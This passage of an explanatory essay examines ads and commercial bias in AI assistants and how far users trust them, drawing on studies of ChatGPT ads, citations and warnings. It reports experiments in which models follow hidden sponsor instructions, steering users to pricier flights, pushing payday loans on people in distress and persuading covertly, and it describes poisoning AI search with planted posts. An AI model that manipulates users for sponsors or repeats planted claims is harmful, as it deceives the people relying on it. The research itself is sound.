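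Independent researchers have tested some of OpenAI's promises. Emma Lurie, Danaë Metaxa and two colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and held more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They collected 3,602 ads, or about three per 100 conversations, and found them clearly separate from the answers. Accounts that appeared to belong to people in poorer neighbourhoods got more ads. The odds of seeing one fell by 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income, so an account from a neighbourhood where that income was $50,000 higher had a little over a third of the odds. The researchers couldn't tell whether OpenAI, the advertisers or the simulated conversations caused the difference.

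SE Ranking, which sells search marketing tools and so has an interest in the subject, studied 50,000 prompts on commercial subjects in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*, the study found that the advertiser was also a cited source in the answer for only 3.63% of ad placements in ChatGPT, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. The low figure is what one would expect if OpenAI is keeping its promise, but it isn't proof, because nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they had bought no ads. Google's higher figure isn't evidence of bias either, since companies that advertise on Google may also have pages that rank well there.

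A stronger test would compare many answers to the same question on an ad-supported plan and an ad-free one. If advertisers appeared equally often on both, the ads would probably not be affecting individual answers. But this test would miss any favouritism the provider had trained into the model both plans use.

A second promise looks less reliable. OpenAI said it would not show ads around sensitive topics such as health or politics, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users*, but SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts and 28.76% of those on news and politics. Some of these prompts may not have been sensitive, though. Search Engine Land cites a question about newspaper subscriptions that brought up an ad for an electricity company. Either OpenAI's rule covers only part of these categories, or its software often fails to apply it.

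### Product feeds and ads inside tools

Many shops send platforms a merchant feed, a file that lists their products with current prices and stock. A feed can help the buyer, because an assistant that relied on an old web page might recommend a dehumidifier that sold out in May. But it can also put a small manufacturer that has no feed at a disadvantage. Paid campaigns are a separate matter, and Google makes existing Shopping campaigns eligible for ads in AI Overviews. A researcher could test whether a feed itself improves a product's placement by listing the same machine at the same price in two shops, only one of which supplies a feed. Outside researchers have tested ads in this way but have not examined feeds as closely.

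Assistants can also use outside tools, such as a program that looks up hotel prices. Many of these tools connect through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way for a model to call other software. *Ads for Agents* (2026) identified 101,363 addresses that offered tools through MCP and studied the ads some of them place in their results. The model reads these ads along with the rest of the result. OpenAI's promise covers the ads OpenAI sells, and OpenAI would find it much harder to promise that an ad inside somebody else's tool doesn't affect the answer.

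Adblock Plus's paid exemptions were easier to check than any of these arrangements because the exemption list was public. Adblock Plus users could also turn off the exemptions for free, whereas people on ChatGPT's Free plan get fewer messages a day if they opt out of ads.

### For and against a few large providers

A large provider can learn from attacks on any of its users and retrain its model to protect the rest, as Hotmail did with spam. It can also afford security tests that a small company could not. Advertising lets it offer its models free to people who would otherwise have a weaker filter, or none. *Monetizing Intelligence* partly supports this. In its economic model, ads can give more people a useful service, but they can leave other customers worse off, including subscribers who pay to avoid ads, because the provider has less reason to make its middle plans good.

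The argument from attack data is stronger for hidden instructions, which a model can learn to ignore, than for false claims. Liu and colleagues invented a concept and published articles about it on sites where anyone could post. Eight of the ten platforms, including ChatGPT and Google's AI search, cited the articles within seven days. After its first citation, ChatGPT cited them in 35% of its answers and repeated their invented details in 10%. Doubao repeated the details in 66%. The test was easy for an attacker because no other page contradicted the articles. When the researchers wrote about a widely discussed subject, the platforms that picked up the articles cited them in 19% of later answers and repeated their distinctive claims in 4%.

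An attack that gets through a popular assistant can mislead all of its users, and it may cost very little. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO company $14 to publicise an invented research topic. The company put 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes, and one AI search platform cited a post within the hour. That was one purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed. Attacks are harder when assistants use different sources. On average, two platforms in the study shared only about seven of their top 20 sites, so an attacker would have to post in many places to reach all ten platforms.

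Critics also worry about commercial bias that users can't see. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which a language model works as a booking assistant for a travel site. Its standing instructions mention that three airlines are sponsors. When a customer asks for a flight to Mumbai, the model can offer a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable unsponsored one for $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average. In another test, the models were instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and did so in 95.8% of conversations with people in financial distress.

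No real provider took part in these experiments, so they aren't evidence that any company does this. They do show that an assistant's operator could do it by adding a sentence that the customer never sees, whereas an ad blocker's developer had to add a visible exception for each sponsor. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) argues that companies that depend on advertising will be tempted to manipulate their users in such ways, as search engines and social networks were. The essay proposes that governments fund public models under public oversight and require companies to disclose paid endorsements.

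Public models would not remove the risk of political pressure. If most people use the same few assistants, a government that wants something hidden has to persuade only a few companies. It would have even more influence over a model it paid for. Wu and Bao warn that any system for favoring some sources could also serve a political agenda. The citation data are at most weak evidence of this. Chinese platforms rarely cited large English-language sites other than technical ones such as GitHub. The Chinese government's blocking of Reddit and YouTube probably contributed, but so did the difference in language.

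### Filters that the user controls

A user who doesn't trust the provider can run a small model on their own computer. There is no fee per message, and the user writes the standing instructions, so a sponsor can't add to them. Bouncer already offers this for posts on X. The drawback is accuracy. Small models were the most likely to follow hidden instructions in Khodayari's tests, and their responses to sponsorship vary widely. Given Maier and colleagues' sponsorship instructions, Phi-4-mini recommended the expensive flight 17% of the time, and the larger Qwen3.5-9B did so 81% of the time. A small model can sort a feed by itself, but it needs a search index to find products.

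Plain-language rules take even less effort, and they work on someone else's assistant. When the customer in the flight experiment asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten open models and from 53.0% to zero on two OpenAI models. The comparison was easy, since there were only two flights and the cheaper one was obviously the better deal. A table can compare only the products that reach the model, so a neutral table of three dehumidifiers won't help if the provider's source rules have already removed the best one. Users also have to know to ask for a table.

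A competing company could sell a filter that checks the assistant's answers for ads, using a detector like the best one that Heineking and colleagues tested. But that detector looked for promotional passages. If advertisers instead paid to make certain words more likely throughout the answer, as in auctions that researchers have designed, there might be no separate ad for the filter to delete. Heineking and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that nobody had yet deployed advertising inside the answers themselves, so such a filter would have little to delete on ChatGPT today.

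Volunteers could also maintain a shared list of bad sources, as they do for ads with EasyList. In *Synthetic Sources?*, a detector classed all 62 pages checked on one cited website as very likely AI-written. A list could block that whole site with one rule, and people who don't want machine-written pages would lose nothing. On Reddit, the detector classed 61 of 520 pages that way. Blocking Reddit would also remove the other 459, most of which people probably wrote. Much of the risk is also on sites like Reddit. According to Liu and colleagues, ordinary users could publish on an average of about 13 of a platform's 20 most cited sites. A useful list would therefore have to cover single pages or accounts, and would need far more volunteers than EasyList has.

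Low uptake may be the biggest obstacle. The consultancy Forrester polled 409 users of AI search, and 83% said they would keep using free versions with ads. In *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, Forrester expects only 6% to switch to a paid plan. People don't always do what they tell pollsters, but if so few would pay to avoid visible ads, even fewer will probably install a filter against hidden bias.

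### Rules on disclosure and choice

The legal requirement to label ads covers the boxes under ChatGPT's answers but is harder to apply to an answer that a payment has influenced only slightly. Wu and Bao propose that providers record which source contributed to each part of an answer, so that a regulator could trace a recommendation back to a sponsor. Such a record would help with paid text but would not reveal a preference that came from training.

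Rules on choice have so far focused on search. After the monopoly ruling, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some search results with rivals but let it keep its Chrome browser. Efforts to make Google share data had produced no tangible results by December 2025, according to *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising*. In August 2026 the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly nonprofit, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strengthen the order, The Current reported. If rivals get useful access to Google's results, someone could build an independent search agent without first indexing the web, though the agent would start from the pages Google ranked highly.

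## 2023–2026: What people trust when an assistant has chosen for them

Disclosure rules and rival assistants help only people who doubt an answer enough to look further. When the office worker in Chicago gets three dehumidifier recommendations, she might doubt a claim about one of the machines, such as that it is quiet enough for a bedroom. She might also doubt the magazine the assistant cites for that claim, or the assistant's decision to show her only these three machines.

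A filter's choices are much harder to judge than a claim, which people can often check, or a magazine, which they form an opinion of over years. A spam folder lets its owner find wanted messages that the filter removed, and each one she finds lowers her trust in the filter. A search agent keeps no such folder, so if it drops the best dehumidifier and she buys the second best, she has no reason to complain. Her trust could stay high even if the filter got worse. But some people may distrust a filter because they can't see what it left out.

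To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to give two groups the same assistant and show only one group what it had rejected. Recent experiments address the question less directly, by measuring how often people checked answers, what raised or lowered their trust, and whether they noticed that someone had influenced the selection.

### How often people check

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a two-week experiment with 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension. For some of them, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up. A control group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, seeing it reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, from 0.61 to 0.38 per search. Agarwal and Sen reported in a later summary that links inside the overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks. People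 who saw the overviews did not find their searches any easier or the results any better.

Pew researchers found even less interest in the cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an overview, people clicked on a source cited in it on about 1% of visits and on an ordinary result on 8%. They clicked on an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see what each overview cited and recorded at most three links per overview, so the 1% may be slightly too low.

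In surveys, people report much more checking. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that about one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check an AI's response.

These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys count people and the browsing data count page visits. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants each asked a chatbot ten questions while the researchers tracked whether they used the mouse to check the citations. Participants checked citations in only 9.8% of the 1,976 answers that had them, but 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once, so people can truthfully tell a pollster that they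 check citations even if they rarely do.

Not checking an answer doesn't always show trust in it either. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, acting on a wrong one wastes ten minutes, and reading a source takes two. Checking then takes two minutes and saves one on average, so even a sceptic would skip it. Checking makes more sense before spending $250 on a dehumidifier, but it also takes longer. *Synthetic Sources?* found that AI search answers with citations had nine on average. The office worker could read all nine pages and still learn nothing about the dehumidifiers the assistant left out.

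People who check an assistant's answers can still rely on it too much. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some trusted the chatbot so much that they asked it to check its own answer. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

### What citations and warnings change

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults identical information, presented either as AI-generated or as ordinary search results. People trusted it less when they thought it came from AI. Adding references raised their trust, and broken or invented references raised it as much as valid ones. Coloured highlighting of the model's certainty lowered trust, even when it marked some passages as highly certain. A company that wants people to trust its assistant therefore has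 a reason to add links and hide the model's uncertainty. But the questions were all about public affairs, and shoppers may respond differently.

Ding and colleagues found that people were a little more discerning. Their participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. One citation raised trust about as much as five. Participants who checked citations also trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

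Warnings seem to change what people think of an assistant more than they change its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But these warnings did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship. The results are still compatible with a slight effect on how sure people were.

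A warning can even increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust in AI-generated information, and some participants took them as a sign of honesty. One said the information was more believable because the AI seemed aware of its limitations.

### Whether people notice a paid recommendation

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

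Afterwards, participants who thought the system had favoured certain books named the ones they suspected. The detection score in the table is the share of these named books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
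| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference to the share of sponsored choices unless the chatbot tried to persuade users. When it did, the share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the warning and labels may have had no effect or may have lowered the share by as much as 12 points.

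When the chatbot persuaded people without a label, only 22.3% noticed any bias. Most of those who noticed could identify the promoted books, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious. Asking for a neutral table defeated sponsored recommendations in tests by Maier and colleagues, but it won't help people who don't suspect bias.

The experiment doesn't show how much harm this would do. The sponsored books were a random selection, so on average they were no worse than the others. A real sponsor may be selling something worse or more expensive, like the flights in Maier's experiment. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search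 group.

In an earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people used chatbots built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, some of which included ads in their answers. Between 67% and 88% of the people who received ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some thought the advertisers' links were references, which may have made the answers more convincing. People rated GPT-4o as more credible with undisclosed ads than with no ads. Disclosure lowered their trust, but about half of those shown a "sponsored" label said they hadn't noticed it. Each version had only about 30 users, so these comparisons are rough.

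People are also poor at recognising native advertising, as Walls and colleagues found with ViralNova's sponsored links. In Salvi's experiment, people detected ads least often in the search group, where sponsored books looked like ordinary results. But the chatbot changed people's choices much more than the search engine did. This comparison is somewhat unfair to older advertising, since the search engine only moved books up the page. A paid article praising a book might have swayed more people.

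Ad labels on social media are also getting harder to notice. *Online ads are becoming harder to spot* (Angus, Hayden and Carah, 2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram recently replaced "sponsored" with a smaller "ad" marker. ChatGPT's current ads, which appear in labelled boxes below the answer, should be easier to recognise than the persuasion in these experiments.

### When a filter changes how people feel

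A filter can also influence people without selling them anything. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For some participants, the extension pushed posts with at least four of these features far down the feed, and for others it inserted extra ones, taken from other participants' feeds, at random positions. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

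The 1,256 participants then rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100.

- With fewer hostile posts, warmth rose by 2.11 points compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06).
- With more hostile posts, it fell by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79).

The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The reordering also lasted only a week. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

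Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no effect on polarization from showing the newest posts first or changing how much people saw from their own side. A filter that selects posts by meaning may be more powerful because it can target hostility directly. But the experiments also differed in platform and year.

The extension worked much like Bouncer, except that the researchers chose the rule. The same software made people warmer or colder towards their opponents depending on which posts it promoted. Yet 74.2% of participants said they hadn't noticed any impact on their experience of X. The maker of a filter that people install to calm their feeds could therefore later reverse its effect without most users noticing.

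### Whether trust follows accuracy

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists check how AI assistants answered questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Many of these problems concerned sources, and 20% of the answers had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. But assistants were improving. According to the EBU and BBC report, 37% of answers to the BBC's own questions had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier study.

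Tests of newer models have had mixed results. When the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda, the chatbots challenged the false claims more often (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims even after it had published articles correcting them. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, described a subtler problem, in which chatbots got the facts right but lacked context and judgement, and so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

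If trust followed accuracy, Gemini's users should have trusted its news answers less than users of other assistants trusted theirs in 2025, and trust should have risen as the assistants improved. Testing this would require surveying each assistant's users alongside each audit, and the available evidence is less direct. Li and Aral found that frequent users of AI search trusted it more than other people did. They may have learned that it works well for their purposes, or they may use it because they already trusted it. But invented references also raised trust in the same experiment, which shows that a company can raise trust without making its answers more accurate.

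Accuracy could also fall without users noticing, because an answer built from poor sources can have just as many links as one built from good sources. McKay and Spina (2026) warn in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* that assistants will rely more on poor websites as good ones block AI crawlers.

### Known names or the assistant's word

One forecast is that people will fall back on names they know, on friends and colleagues, and on material whose origin they can verify. There is some self-reported evidence for this. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey suggesting that a familiar news brand makes an AI answer more credible. The article appeared in Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, who have an interest in that conclusion. Agarwal and Sen also tried sending a third group of participants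 to Google's conversational AI Mode for every search, but many dropped out and some installed other extensions to get around it.

The opposite forecast is that people will accept what the assistant tells them. The evidence for this comes mostly from behaviour. People rarely open the sources, and most of the people Salvi's chatbot steered didn't notice. But a person can rely on an assistant without trusting it much. Ibrahim's warnings lowered trust in the chatbot without clearly reducing its influence, and Li and Aral's participants trusted AI answers less than ordinary search results. The most likely outcome seems to be between the two forecasts, with people saying they prefer sources they know but still accepting the assistant's answer when checking takes effort. For large purchases and medical decisions, more of them will probably ask a friend or look for a familiar name.

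Proof of origin would only partly help readers. A newspaper can sign an article, much as senders sign email with DKIM, to prove who published it and that nobody has changed it. The signature doesn't show that the article is true, and it covers only the newspaper's own words, not an assistant's summary of them. The assistant could check the signature before summarising and display a badge, but readers would have to trust that it had checked. If people respond to badges as they do to references, they would trust a false badge as much as a real one.

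### Honest producers nobody has heard of

Neither outcome is good for an honest producer without a reputation. If people stick to familiar names, they won't look for an unknown one. If they rely on the assistant, the producer depends on its choice, and a strict filter may reject a good newcomer along with the fakes.

Producers usually become known by attracting visitors, some of whom come back. Suppose a small website that tests dehumidifiers would get 10,000 visitors a month from searches that now trigger an AI Overview, and 2% of visitors subscribe to its newsletter. If it loses clicks at the average rate in Agarwal and Sen's experiment:

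- Visitors: 10,000 × 0.38 / 0.61 ≈ 6,230
- New subscribers: 6,230 × 0.02 ≈ 125, down from 200

Low-ranked sites may lose fewer visitors, because the top three results lost the most clicks. But large publishers can negotiate licences to make up for lost visitors, and Agarwal and Sen point out that small publishers lack the bargaining power to do so.

An assistant can also lead people to things they would have missed. *The Washington Post* randomly gave some of its readers an AI answer above their search results, citing up to five articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a study of 37,561 of these readers, found that AI search made their collective attention more diverse. But every article came from the *Post*, so the readers already knew the source, and the AI didn't have to judge whether an unfamiliar one was trustworthy.

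A search agent could give newcomers a better chance by listing the products it rejected and its reasons, as Bouncer does with posts. Few shoppers would read the list, but a manufacturer could learn that its dehumidifier was rejected for lacking an independent test, and arrange one. The maker of a fake brand could also use the list to invent a better test report.
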